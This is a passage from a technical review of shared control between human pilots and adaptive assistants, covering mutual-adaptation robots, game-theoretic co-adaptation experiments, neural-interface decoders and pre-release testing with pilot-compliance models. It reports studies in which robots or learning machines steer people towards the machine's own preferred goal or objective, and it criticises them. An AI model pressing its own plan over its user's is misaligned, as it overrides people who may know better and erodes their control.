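| After then switching | 0% | 45% | 40% | 15% | 0% | 0.43 |

The mean is also the robot's estimate of the probability that the person will switch at the next disagreement. After two refusals, it is only about one in six.

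The length of the model's memory affects how well it estimates a person's adaptability. A preliminary study with 30 people used a memory of one step. In 23% of cases, person and robot kept swapping strategies, like two pedestrians who step aside in the same direction. When the person went back to their original plan, the model counted this as following the robot's previous move and classed the person as adaptable. A memory of three steps described people's behaviour in this task better.

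Flight would need a longer time scale. At the drone assistant's five cycles per second, three steps last 0.6 seconds, and a pilot may need 0.2 or 0.3 seconds to react. Refusals in two consecutive cycles would often be a single decision counted twice. A flight version would have to treat a longer stretch of flying as one exchange, or it would label pilots stubborn before they had time to respond.

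### Guiding or yielding

When only the robot can move the machine, a robot rewarded only for the result would always pursue its own goal. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) therefore added a penalty for disagreeing with the person. In the study, a robot arm could fetch either of two bottles. It earned 11 points for the better bottle and 10 for the other, and lost 0.32 points for each step towards a bottle the person did not want. The penalty was smaller when the person could not tell which bottle the arm was heading for, such as when it moved straight ahead.

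Holding out for the better bottle gains one point, so it is worthwhile if the disagreement lasts three steps (0.96 points) but not four (1.28). A person with a known adaptability takes 1/adaptability steps to switch on average. Ignoring discounting and the end of the task, the robot should guide the person if

$$\frac{0.32}{\text{adaptability}}<1$$

which means an adaptability above 0.32. After two refusals, the estimated mean of 0.17 favours yielding.

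The actual planner also considers what each move would reveal about the person. It keeps joint probabilities for the person's goal and adaptability, and works out in advance what to do for each combination of those probabilities and arm position. This planner can act just to gain information, which Javdani's method and the collision avoidance logic never do. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) describes the arm starting straight ahead, between the bottles, to test whether the person follows its lead or keeps pushing the joystick to one side. The paper also mentions a related model in which a robot may fail on purpose to teach its partner what the robot can't do, which would rarely be acceptable in an aircraft.

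### How people responded

The researchers tested the arm with 51 people, who each did the task three times. They asked each person which bottle the arm should take first, then programmed the arm to treat the other as better. One group worked with the mutually adaptive robot, and another with a robot that adapted to them but never tried to change their minds. The third group worked with a robot that ignored the joystick and always followed its programmed preference.

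| Robot | What happened | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Adapts to the person only | 15 of 17 people got their preferred bottle every time | Highest, but not significantly above the mutually adaptive robot |
| Mutually adaptive | 9 of 16 people ended with the robot's choice in the last trial, and 12 of 16 did so at least once | 3.94 out of 5 |
| Ignores the person | Always fetched its own choice | Significantly lower than for the mutually adaptive robot (p = 0.010) |

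The mutually adaptive robot earned significantly more points than the one that only followed people's wishes (p = 0.001). But one bottle was better only because the researchers had programmed the robot to treat it that way. The score therefore measured how often people gave way to the robot, and giving way did not benefit them.

Trust in the two adaptive robots did not differ significantly, but with groups of 16 and 17 people, this doesn't establish that people trusted them equally. The researchers told both of those groups that the robot had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs. They don't report giving this warning to the third group, whose lower trust may partly reflect surprise.

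The table-carrying experiment, run online with videos of the robot, gave a similar result. When the robot estimated people's adaptability, 57% of them adopted its strategy, compared with 26% when the person and robot swapped roles so that the robot could learn the person's preference (p = 0.036).

Adding speech had a larger effect. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) gave the table-carrying robot a second estimate, of how likely the person was to obey a spoken command. In an experiment with 151 people, 60% adopted the robot's strategy when it could only move. When it could also give an instruction such as "Let's rotate the table clockwise", everyone did, and their trust in the robot was equivalent to that with movement alone. When it could instead say "I think I know the best way of doing the task", 79% did, which was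 not significantly more than with movement alone. Many people didn't believe this claim, and dropping "I think" did not significantly increase adoption.

### What yielding teaches people

Both versions of the model treat adaptability as fixed during a task. Between tasks, it seems to depend partly on what people have learned about the robot.

In one follow-up, 43 people carried the table in two rounds of two trials. Those who had insisted on their own way in the first round came to trust the robot more. The researchers expected this to make them more willing to follow it, but only 13% changed strategy in the second round. Their own way had worked, and they had become more confident in it.

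In another experiment, 58 people carried the table and then had to pass the robot in a corridor. Of those who had insisted on their own strategy with the table, 79% insisted again in the corridor. One explained that the robot would eventually move, "so I stood my ground". Those who had gone along with the robot's strategy with the table split evenly between insisting and giving way in the corridor. Some of them refused to move because they were already on the right-hand side, where they thought people should walk.

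An assistant that yields whenever a pilot resists may teach the pilot to resist. An estimate of the pilot's adaptability from one flight is a reasonable but weak starting point for the next. Adaptability in the table task explained about 12% of the variation in the corridor task. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) uses a similar quantity, the probability that a person learns what the robot can really do, and notes that it depends on the task and the population.

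### Estimating how deeply a person reasons

Adaptability describes whether a person will change plans, but even a person who keeps the same plan may steer differently depending on what they expect the assistant to do. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* estimates this from the machine's motion using a level-k model, which ranks people by how many steps of strategic reasoning they take.

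The simplest simulated person plans as if the assistant did nothing. The software computes the assistant's best response to that person, then a person's best response to that assistant, and so on until it has five human policies. For example, if two people are pushing a heavy trolley, someone at the lowest level pushes as hard as they would alone, and someone at the next level allows for a partner who expects them to push that hard.

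During use, the method repeats four steps, every 0.06 seconds in one experiment and every 0.1 seconds in the other:

1. It predicts how the machine would have moved under each of the five policies, given what the assistant did.
2. It measures how far each prediction was from the actual motion and adds this to that policy's running error R. A forgetting factor can shrink older errors.
3. It turns the running errors into probabilities:

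$$p_j=\frac{e^{-\beta R_j}}{\sum_i e^{-\beta R_i}}$$

4. It chooses the assistant's next command by minimising the expected cost over all five policies, weighted by these probabilities.

The setting β controls how strongly the errors affect the probabilities. With β at 1.2 and two policies, running errors of 1 and 3 would give the policy with the smaller error a probability of 92%. The method infers the effect of the person's command from the motion, so it doesn't need to measure the command itself. However, a gust of wind or an inaccurate model of the machine could look like a change in the person's reasoning.

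The researchers tested the method in simulations of a standard mathematical control problem and a two-jointed robot arm whose tip the person pushes while the robot drives the joints. Each simulated person drew randomly from the five policies in fixed proportions, which the method had to estimate. In the control problem, the estimate's error, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (0 is a perfect match), fell from 0.43–0.47 to 0.002–0.042 within eight seconds. The method did worse on the arm, where the divergence was still 0.16–0.48 after a minute, although it had identified the most common policy in all three cases.

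The researchers also compared their way of choosing a command with two simpler rules that used the same estimates. One responded only to the most likely policy, and the other averaged the assistant's five stored responses.

| Control problem | New method | Most likely policy only | Average of stored responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost to the robot | 112 | 188 | 155 |
| Robot's effort | 26 | 182 | 122 |
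| Person's effort | 68 | 65 | 62 |

The new method cut the robot's cost by 40% and 28%, but the simulated person worked 4% to 8% harder. That may be a poor trade-off if the assistant is meant to relieve a tired pilot. For the arm, the new method's cost was 11, while the two simpler rules had costs in the hundreds of thousands. Such a large gap probably means they were close to losing control of the arm, which makes them a poor standard of comparison.

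The researchers tested the method only on simulated people, who followed exactly the policies it was designed to identify. A real pilot might use none of those policies, and the method, like TALENTS, could then describe that pilot only in terms of its existing strategies. The researchers also set the forgetting factor to 1 in both simulations, so the method never discounted old errors. They therefore did not test how well it follows a pilot whose behaviour changes during a flight.

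### When the pilot has a good reason to refuse

Guiding people makes sense only if the assistant's plan is better than theirs. Nikolaidis and colleagues justify it on the grounds that robots may have information that people lack, but a pilot may also have information that the assistant lacks. For example, a drone's assistant may choose the nearer of two landing pads because it hasn't detected a child the pilot has seen walking towards that pad.

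The adaptability model has no way to learn this, because each refusal lowers its estimate of the pilot's willingness to switch while the two goals keep their values of 11 and 10 points. It can't distinguish a pilot who knows something important from a stubborn one. The assistant could instead treat refusals as evidence about the plan too. Suppose it starts 90% sure that its pad is better, and pilots refuse a good plan half the time and a bad one 90% of the time. Two refusals would lower its confidence to about 74%, and a third to about 61%.

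The experiments could not show the harm from bad guidance, because the researchers had defined the robot's goal as the better one. They do suggest that people who trust the robot more and have less confidence in themselves would be most at risk, since these people were more likely to follow it in the repeated table task. Novice pilots often fit that description. The spoken commands that persuaded everyone gave no reason that people could have checked.

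The main safeguard in these methods is that the robot gives way to people who keep insisting. How soon it gives way depends on the rewards and penalties the designer sets. If each step of disagreement carries a penalty of 0.32, a one-point advantage for the robot's goal justifies three steps, and a five-point advantage justifies 15. The robot can also yield too late. In simulations with people who never switched goals, it sometimes reached its own goal because the person had started by moving straight ahead, and the arm was almost there by the time it recognised that they would not switch. A drone pilot near the ground might not have time to refuse repeatedly.

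Designers can turn guidance off by setting adaptability to zero and giving both goals the same value, so that the assistant helps with whatever the pilot seems to want. That would be a sensible default wherever the pilot can see things that the assistant can't. The level-k method has no such safeguard, since it assumes that person and robot share a known goal. Using all five policies protects it from relying on the wrong policy, but it can still pursue the wrong goal.

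Pilots can also object sooner if they can tell what the assistant is trying to do. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), a robot arm that predicts the person wants a tissue moves in a way that clearly points to the tissue, rather than taking the most efficient path, which might also lead to a cup. This lets the person correct a wrong guess early. In *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026), the robot conveys its intention by changing how it responds to the person's input, and user studies found better performance and closer agreement between person and robot. But guidance that a person can feel also steers them, so it could make a mistaken plan harder to resist even if it makes the mistake easier to notice.

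## When pilot and assistant learn at the same time

Most of the training methods so far keep either the pilot or the assistant fixed. A simulated pilot keeps its habits while the assistant learns, or people get used to an assistant that has finished learning. Even the adaptability estimates treat a person's willingness to switch as constant during a task. If pilot and assistant both keep learning, each has to learn about a changing partner.

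Suppose an assistant softens the pilot's turns to make the flight smoother, and the pilot compensates by pushing harder. The assistant adjusts by softening the turns more, and the pilot pushes harder still. Each responds sensibly to what the other just did, but both end up working harder for the same turn. Game theory, the mathematics of decision-makers whose results depend on each other's choices, can predict what behavior such a pair will settle into.

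### A game with one number each

Suppose the human chooses a push h and the machine chooses a push m, and each wants a low cost:

$$c_H=h^2+(h+m-2)^2\qquad\qquad c_M=m^2+(m-h)^2$$

The human wants the two pushes to add up to 2 while making little effort, and would ideally have the machine supply the whole push (h = 0, m = 2). The machine's objective is to push gently and stay close to what the human does, which it would meet best if both did nothing.

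For any fixed m, the human's cheapest reply is h = 1 − m/2. For any fixed h, the machine's is m = h/2. Where the pair settles depends on which of these replies each side takes into account:

- At a Nash equilibrium, each action is the best reply to the other, so neither side can gain by changing its own action alone.
- At a human-led Stackelberg equilibrium, the human chooses h knowing that the machine will answer with its best reply.
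- At a machine-led Stackelberg equilibrium, the machine chooses m knowing that the human will answer with theirs.

| Outcome | h | m | Human's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.28 | 0.32 |
| Human-led Stackelberg | 0.92 | 0.46 | 1.23 | 0.43 |
| Machine-led Stackelberg | 0.77 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 0.31 |

Both sides have lower costs at the machine-led equilibrium than at the Nash equilibrium, so neither would choose the Nash point over it. A pair that settles at the Nash point stays there because both must change to reach the better result. If the machine alone raises its push from 0.40 to 0.46, its cost is higher until the human responds by easing off.

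In this game, the human does better as a follower than as a leader because the machine takes on more of the work when it leads. This result depends on the particular cost functions used. A leader in such a game does at least as well as at the Nash point, but a follower may do better or worse.

### How the adaptation rate moves the outcome

Now let the machine learn by gradient descent, which means moving its push a little in whichever direction lowers its cost:

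$$m\;\leftarrow\; m-\text{adaptation rate}\times(4m-2h)$$

With a learning rate of 0.25, a single update moves the machine to its best reply, h/2, while a rate of 0.125 moves it halfway there. Suppose the human learns by trying slightly different pushes and judging each one after a single machine update.

| Adaptation rate | Share of its reply the machine completes | h | m | Human's cost | Machine's cost |
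|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | 0% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.28 | 0.32 |
| 0.125 | 50% | 0.87 | 0.43 | 1.24 | 0.38 |
| 0.25 | 100% | 0.92 | 0.46 | 1.23 | 0.43 |

Both cost functions are the same in every row, so only the adaptation rate changed the outcome. When the machine adapts slowly, pushing harder adds only the human's own extra effort. A fast machine adds half as much again to any extra effort, which makes pushing harder more worthwhile. The side that adapts faster therefore becomes the follower, so a human paired with a faster machine leads, perhaps without knowing it.

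This depends on the human noticing how the machine responds. If the human also used gradient descent and treated the machine's push as fixed at each step, the pair could settle only at the Nash point, whatever their learning rates, because both slopes are zero only there. The rates would still determine whether the pair settled at all. With both rates at 0.45, either side would settle if the other held still, but when both learn, they overshoot each other's changes and their distance from the Nash point grows by about 20% with each update.

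### Three experiments with people

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, tested whether people behave as these calculations predict. They recruited 20 people online for each of three experiments. Participants moved a cursor or finger sideways to set h, and a bar on the screen showed their cost. They were told to keep the bar as small as possible. They could not see the machine's action, and the software sometimes reversed left and right between trials so that they could not memorise the answer.

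The researchers chose cost functions that place the possible outcomes far apart. The costs below follow from those functions.

| Predicted outcome | h | m | Human's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Human-led Stackelberg | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Consistent conjectures | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine's optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |
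| Human's optimum | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.185 |

In the first experiment, the machine adapted by gradient descent at one of seven rates from 0 to 1. Each person completed two 40-second trials at each rate, in random order. At the slowest rate, people's actions differed significantly from the human-led Stackelberg prediction but not from the Nash prediction. At the fastest rate, the reverse was true. Moving from the Nash to the Stackelberg outcome is predicted to lower the human's cost function by 44% without raising the machine's.

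At a rate of 0 the machine did not adapt, because the researchers had fixed its action at the Nash value. At a rate of 1 it copied the human. These two extremes therefore show that people can find their best reply to a constant and to a machine that copies them, but not that two learners can find an equilibrium together. The rates in between are closer to real co-adaptation. If the machine updated with every sample, 60 times a second, it would take almost four seconds to close half the gap to its best reply at a rate of 0.003, and about a thirtieth of a second at a rate of 0.3.

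The second experiment gave the machine a model of the person. In two 20-second trials, the machine played a rule of the form m = slope × h + constant, changing only the constant, and measured how far the person's action moved in response. It then adopted the best rule for a person who responds that way, and repeated the process ten times. In theory, the pair should end where each side's belief about the other is correct, the "consistent conjectures" row. The slopes of the rules shifted significantly toward this outcome, but the actions did not. People's costs fell and the machine's rose.

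In the third experiment, the machine changed the slope instead of the constant, compared its own cost in the two trials, and moved the slope in the direction that lowered that cost. This steered people towards the machine's optimum. The predicted final slope is 5/11. At that slope, the machine's movement in response to the person's cancels any benefit the person would get from moving away from zero. After ten rounds, the machine's costs were not significantly above their minimum, though its slopes had not quite reached the predicted value.

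People in the third experiment still made the bar as small as the machine's rule allowed, but the machine had chosen a rule under which their best choice also served the machine's objective. Their predicted cost is 20% higher than at the human-led equilibrium but a third lower than at the Nash point, so a person might not feel worse off. Chasnov and colleagues conclude that such algorithms may need limits when a machine's goals differ from people's. An assistant rewarded for smooth flight or low battery use has such goals, and could learn to steer its pilot without anyone intending it.

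### Reaching the human's optimum without seeing the cost

Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025), in *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, turned the same technique to the person's benefit. Human and machine share one cost, but only the human knows it. The machine sees actions and never the cost itself. It keeps a guess (ĥ, m̂) at the best pair of actions and plays

$$m=L\,(h-\hat h)+\hat m$$

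where L is the slope of its response. Each iteration has two trials. In one, L is 0, so the machine holds still at m̂ while the person finds their best action, which becomes the new ĥ. In the other, L is 1, so the machine moves with the person, and the place where the person brings it becomes the new m̂.

The experiments used the cost ½h² + ½m², which is lowest when both actions are 0. Suppose the machine's first guess at this minimum is (h, m) = (0.2, 0.6). When the machine holds its action fixed, the person moves to h = 0. When the machine responds to the person with a slope of 1, it plays m = h + 0.4. The person then minimizes the cost along that line by choosing h = −0.2, which puts the machine at m = 0.2. The new guess is (0, 0.2), and the next two are (0, 0.1) and (0, 0.05), halving the error each time. Once the guess is right, the person has no reason to move the machine away from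 it, so the guess stops changing.

In the version with one action each, 80 people played ten iterations, with ten people starting from each of eight guesses. The guesses converged quickly on the true optimum and closely matched the simulations. Another 60 people played versions in which the human, the machine or both controlled two numbers, and the results were similar.

The method assumes that the person's cost stays the same, that the person settles on their best reply within each trial, and that the machine sticks to its rule until they do. Trials lasted 10 or 25 seconds, and the machine used only the last five. The experiments also used an easy cost, in which the human's best action doesn't depend on the machine's. Isa and colleagues mention preliminary experiments in which the method also worked with costs that tie the two actions together more closely, but they give no data. Most importantly,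 the researchers told people what to minimise. They acknowledge this as a key limitation, since a real user's cost is unknown and may not be stable.

A more complex vehicle would also need more trials. With two numbers on each side, each iteration took five 25-second trials, so ten iterations took about 21 minutes. If the same pattern held, a drone whose pilot and assistant each command three velocities would need ten trials per iteration, or about 42 minutes for ten iterations. For much of that time, the assistant would be following a rule it had chosen for learning rather than for helping the pilot.

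A later poster by Isa, *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play*, extends the theory to people who learn imperfectly. If f is the hidden cost, f* its lowest value and z_k the pair of actions after k rounds, then

$$\mathbb{E}[f(z_k)-f^*]\;\le\;\rho^k\,\bigl(f(z_0)-f^*\bigr)+\varepsilon$$

with ρ between 0 and 1. The excess cost shrinks by a constant factor each round until it reaches a floor ε, which comes from noise in the person's choices. A stronger response by the machine speeds up progress but raises the floor. The proof assumes that the cost is smooth, that it has no flat regions or false minima away from the best value, and that the machine's rules let the pair move in useful directions. The poster reports 80 participants, ten per starting guess. Those are the numbers from the 2025 experiment, so this is probably the same data and not a replication.

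### How fast should a decoder adapt?

The best evidence about adaptation rates in continuous control comes from devices that people operate with muscle or brain signals. A program called a decoder translates these signals into movement. Users learn to produce signals that the decoder handles well while the decoder learns to interpret the user, so the decoder closely resembles an assistant that adapts in flight.

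In *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, Madduri (2024) placed 64 electrodes on the forearms of 14 people. A decoder converted their muscle activity into the velocity of a cursor, which they used to follow an unpredictably moving target for five minutes at a time. Each decoder began with random settings. About every 20 seconds, the software calculated the best decoder for the latest data and mixed it with the old one. The slow version kept 75% of the old decoder at each update, and the fast version kept 25%. After three updates, or about a minute, the slow version retained 42% of the original settings and the fast version less than 2%.

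People tracked the target better with the slow decoder and improved more during each trial (p < 0.001). Madduri's estimates of how people turned what they saw into muscle activity changed less with the fast decoder, which suggests that the decoder changed too quickly for people to learn it. Waggoner (2026), in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, challenges this kind of inference because estimates made while user and decoder are working together reflect both of them, and so can't by themselves show how much the user changed. The difference in tracking doesn't depend on those estimates.

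A simpler possible explanation for the fast decoder's poor results is that it absorbs more of the noise in each 20-second sample. If the errors in successive samples are independent, its settings end up with about twice as much random error as the slow decoder's. It might have done worse even with a user who had stopped learning, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

Slower adaptation is not always better. In Madduri's preliminary tests, a decoder that kept 50% of its old settings did about as well as one that kept 75%, and only the fastest version caused problems. In simulations, De Santis (2021), in *A Framework for Optimizing Co-adaptation in Body-Machine Interfaces*, also found that a fairly broad range of rates worked well for a given user. Many of the best decoders for brain implants adapt quickly, perhaps because their users have had more practice. A damaged aircraft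 may not leave time for gradual learning, and when Habboush and Yildiz slowed one part of their adaptive aircraft controller a hundredfold, the simulated pilot's tracking became much worse.

Madduri's study also showed that a decoder can shift work onto its user. A higher penalty on the decoder's own effort, meaning the size of its settings, made it amplify muscle signals less and raised people's estimated effort (p < 0.05), while tracking stayed about the same. Some people worked less when the decoder did more, others used the extra amplification to move faster, and others did some of both. Tracking error alone would not have revealed these effects. Gillam (2026) reports in *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework* that the study has since appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* and that the team plans to extend the approach to exoskeletons and wearable devices.

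A designer could also keep the decoder fixed. *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Merel, Pianto and colleagues, 2015) argues that with the right fixed decoder, only the user needs to learn for the pair to reach its best performance. That decoder is hard to find in advance. *Co-adaptive learning over a countable space* (Rabadi, 2016) proves that adapting beats a fixed decoder with high probability if the pair's total error, plus a safety margin, is below the lowest error expected with the fixed decoder. Designers usually don't know that lowest expected error, because it depends on how well the user would have learned. They would have to let people practise with a good fixed decoder and compare the results with those from adapting.

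### What the assistance-game theorem guarantees

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi et al., July 2026) gave the first efficient learning methods with a guarantee for a human and an assistant who both learn. In each round, the human sees a goal θ and acts. The assistant then sees the action, but not the goal, and acts too. Both receive the same reward r, between 0 and 1. The pair has to develop a code in which the human's actions both help achieve the goal and signal to the assistant what to do.

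The theorem measures success by assistance regret, which compares the pair's total reward over T rounds with that of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight:

$$R_T=\kappa\,\max_{\pi_H,\pi_A}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H,\pi_A;\theta_t)\;-\;\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

The factor κ sets how much of the best total the pair has to match. Here it is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. If the best pair of policies would have earned 90 points in 100 rounds and the learners earned 50, their regret is 0.63 × 90 − 50, or about 7 points.

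Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that this regret grows no faster than about T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero, but halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the human and assistant agree in advance on a code for announcing changes of plan, it takes only about four times as many.

The 63% is a worst-case minimum, and many pairs could do better. But no efficient method can guarantee more unless P = NP, which most experts believe is false. The problem is hard because there are so many possible policies. With ten goals and six actions each, there are almost three trillion pairs of policies.

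The theorem makes an unrealistic demand of the human, who has to run a particular algorithm that plans for both players, then carry out their own half of the plan and rarely change it. The assistant's algorithm adapts quickly to whichever plan the human is following. In the muscle-signal study, by contrast, a machine that adapted more slowly worked better, but the people in that study were beginners whose own behaviour was changing. Both results fit the idea that one side should keep its behaviour steady long enough for the other to learn. Isa and colleagues' algorithm also does this, by keeping the machine's rule fixed throughout each trial.

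The theorem makes two other assumptions that would not hold in flight. The sequence of goals can't depend on what the assistant does, which rules out a pilot who picks a harder landing site after coming to trust the assistant. Each round's reward must depend only on that round's actions and goal, but a bad command in flight affects what happens afterward.

### What has been tested in flight

None of these results comes from a flight task. The game experiments used a cursor and a bar or circle on a screen, and no experiment with people supports the assistance-game theorem. Madduri's tracking task is the closest to flying, because people had to correct a changing error continuously, but a cursor has no momentum and can't crash. Isa's poster also includes a test in which two agents balance a pole on a cart. *Toward Adaptive Cooperation* (2024) applies game theory directly to shared control,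 with a controller that identifies how the person is acting and redesigns itself accordingly, but it reports only simulations and a plan for a study with people. NASA's flights with adaptive controllers put two learners in the same aircraft, but those flights weren't designed to test predictions about equilibria.

Delay is the main reason to expect different results in flight. In the first experiment by Chasnov and colleagues, people did best with a machine that copied them immediately. An assistant that added a copy of the pilot's command to the original would double every correction. According to the earlier crossover calculation, the control loop would stay stable with a total delay of 0.2 seconds, but with 0.4 seconds it would oscillate more and more unless the pilot learned in time to make smaller corrections.

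## Testing the pair before release

Among assistants trained by reinforcement learning, only those for small drones have shared control of real aircraft with people. A team that wants to release an assistant for wider use can put it through four tests, from the cheapest to the most realistic.

| Test | What passing shows | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pilot models | The assistant does not depend on the exact habits of its training pilots | Whether real pilots resemble any of the models |
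| Deliberately wrong pilot models | The pair copes when particular design assumptions fail | Problems that nobody thought to simulate |
| Simulator trials with people | People can learn to use the assistant within the length of the trial | Rare failures, behaviour in real danger, and habits that take months to form |
| Supervised flight | The pair copes with real wind, sensors and delays | What happens without a supervisor, and failures too rare to appear in the flights |

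### Held-out pilot models

The earlier diagnostic comparison used one held-out pilot model, but a release test needs several, built by different methods. Benchmarks of zero-shot coordination, many of them cooking games, work in a similar way. They pair an agent with unfamiliar partners and record the team's score, which researchers then summarise in one or more of these ways:

- The average score across all the held-out partners.
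- The cross-play score, which pairs agents from separate training runs of the same method. A low score suggests that each run has produced its own private conventions.
- The score as a share of what a best response to the same partner achieves. In the earlier diagnostic example, a controller scored 80 with a pilot model and a specialist scored 150, so the controller's share is 53%.
- The score with the worst partner.

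An assistant with a high average success rate can still be dangerous with some pilots. Suppose one assistant lands 95% of the time with each of nine pilot models and 20% with a tenth, while another lands 85% of the time with all ten. The first has the higher average, 87.5%, but most teams would rather release the second.

These benchmarks leave out much of what matters in flight. Most of their partners are programs that never adapt to the agent. A cooking game also has no crashes, and its score doesn't measure how hard the partner had to work, so a flight test should record crashes, oscillations and stick activity as well as success.

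### Why an average pilot makes the risk look too low

Some of the best records of how pilots respond to an automatic system come from collision avoidance advisories. Londner and Moss, in *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories*, analysed 80,955 encounters that US radars recorded between 2008 and 2016. In each encounter, the first advisory TCAS issued was to climb or descend. They counted the pilot as complying if the aircraft reached at least 400 feet per minute in the advised direction within 15 seconds.

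| Type of encounter | Share of all encounters | Pilots who complied |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 56% |
| Descend advice, not on parallel approaches | 21.8% | 69% |
| Climb advice, not on parallel approaches | 46.2% | 58% |
| Advice to reverse vertical direction, not on parallel approaches | 19.5% | 47% |
| All advice on approaches to parallel runways | 32.0% | 45% |
| Advice to reverse vertical direction on parallel approaches | 15.7% | 7% |

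In the last row, 99% of the advisories told a descending pilot to climb, which would normally mean abandoning the landing. Refusing was often reasonable, because pilots on parallel approaches can often see the other aircraft, and US crews may disregard an advisory if they can see the traffic and are sure they will stay clear of it. The definition of compliance also exaggerates some of the differences, because a pilot already descending at 500 feet per minute counts as complying with a descend advisory without changing anything.

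Londner and Moss then simulated almost four million encounters with two pilot models. One looked up a compliance rate for the circumstances of each encounter. The other always used 66%, the average of the looked-up rates. The researchers compared the models by risk ratio, the probability of a near collision with TCAS divided by the probability without it. With the encounter-specific model, the risk ratio was 21% higher when both aircraft had TCAS and 11% higher when only one did. The simulation had no parallel approaches, so the 7% figure did not contribute to this gap.

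The gap arises because compliance and its benefit vary together. If p is the probability that a pilot complies and b is how much complying lowers the probability of a near collision, the average reduction in risk is

$$\overline{p\,b}=\bar p\,\bar b+\mathrm{Cov}(p,b)$$

In the simulation, pilots tended to comply less in the encounters where complying helped most, so the covariance between compliance and its benefit was negative. A flat average leaves out this covariance and therefore overestimates how many near collisions TCAS prevents.

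Suppose pilots face 100 dangerous encounters and 100 milder ones. Without advice, 50 of the dangerous encounters and 10 of the milder ones would end in a near collision. Suppose also that following the advice always prevents the near collision. If pilots comply in 50% of the dangerous encounters and 82% of the milder ones, about 27 near collisions remain. A model that uses the 66% average for both groups predicts about 20.

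The true gap may be smaller than 21%, because pilots in real danger might comply more often than the simulated pilots did. Complying helped most in simulated encounters that typically involved aircraft flying level and head-on. The compliance rates used for these encounters came partly from real encounters in which pilots probably could see the other aircraft and safely ignore the advice.

*A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2017), an earlier version of the study, compared four pilot models, and the estimated risk rose as the models became more specific. A less specific pilot model could also understate the risk of a landing assistant. For example, if pilots accept most corrections at altitude but resist them near the ground, a simulated pilot with one average acceptance rate will make the assistant look safer than it is.

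### Deliberately wrong pilot models

Held-out models usually represent pilots whom the designers consider plausible. The next test uses pilots who break the assistant's assumptions. For a landing assistant, they might include pilots who:

- react much faster or much more slowly than any training pilot
- want to land somewhere the assistant doesn't recognise as a landing site
- cooperate until the last few metres and then refuse every correction
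- stop aiming carefully after several successful landings
- freeze with the stick held to one side.

A reasonable minimum is that the pair does no worse than the same simulated pilot does alone.

People outside the design team should build some of these models, because designers tend to adjust a system until it passes their own tests. ACAS Xa may be an example. Its validation studies simulated encounters without altitude errors and added the errors to the final separation afterwards. When Stroeve instead let the errors affect the advice during the encounter, the estimated probability of a near collision in encounters with turns rose by 63% for ACAS Xa and 5.6% for TCAS. Stroeve suggests that tuning ACAS Xa with the simpler method may have made it less robust. ACAS Xa also started from a lower risk in these encounters, so the same absolute increase would be a larger percentage.

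In the same simulations, pilot behaviour usually added more risk than sensor errors did. It also mattered much more than whether the aircraft carried TCAS or ACAS Xa.

ACAS Xu, the version for large uncrewed aircraft, depends even more on its pilot. Starting a few minutes before a possible conflict, it shows the remote pilot which headings and vertical speeds to avoid. The pilot has to choose a manoeuvre, perhaps after consulting air traffic control. If the conflict continues, the system tells the pilot to turn, climb or descend.

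*The critical impact of remote pilot modelling in evaluation of detect-and-avoid systems* (Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean, 2024) presents a model of the remote pilot for evaluating ACAS Xu. Its settings control how the pilot interprets the guidance, how long they take to respond, whether they turn, change altitude or do both, and how sharply they manoeuvre. The model has 26 settings when the pilot's behaviour is fixed and 40 when it varies at random.

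The researchers simulated 72 encounters between two aircraft with ACAS Xu. The table shows how often the aircraft failed to stay "well clear", a safety margin much wider than the one for a near collision. These runs had no sensor errors.

| What both simulated pilots did | Failed to stay well clear |
|---|---|
| Followed the early guidance by turning and changing altitude | 2.8% |
| The same, but took 10 seconds longer to consult air traffic control | 9.7% |
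| Took 10 seconds longer and only changed altitude | 23.6% |
| Took 10 seconds longer and only turned | 27.8% |
| Ignored the early guidance and followed only the later instructions | 75.0% |

Quick responses sometimes made matters worse. In one encounter, pilots with a response delay of 14.5 seconds got past each other after some weaving. When the delay was mostly 4.5 seconds, the aircraft got stuck in a livelock, repeatedly turning away from each other and back again. They were still doing so when the simulation ended, five minutes after they should have passed. Adding sensor errors broke the livelock in seven of ten runs, so a simulation with perfect sensors can also exaggerate a problem.

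Real pilots would probably not weave for that long. The model leaves out right-of-way rules and air traffic controllers who can see both aircraft, either of which might stop the weaving. But Stroeve and colleagues warn that software that follows the guidance automatically could get stuck weaving. Tests should therefore include pilots who respond faster than expected as well as slower ones.

### Simulator trials with people

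People may respond in ways that a model's structure rules out. Stroeve and colleagues summarise a simulator trial in which remote pilots used an early version of ACAS Xu. The pilots followed 94% of vertical instructions, both first and later ones. They also followed 94% of first horizontal instructions, but less than half from the fourth update onwards, which the trial's researchers attributed to the large number of updates. The remote-pilot model fixes how each simulated pilot will respond at the start of each run, so no simulated pilot becomes less compliant as updates accumulate.

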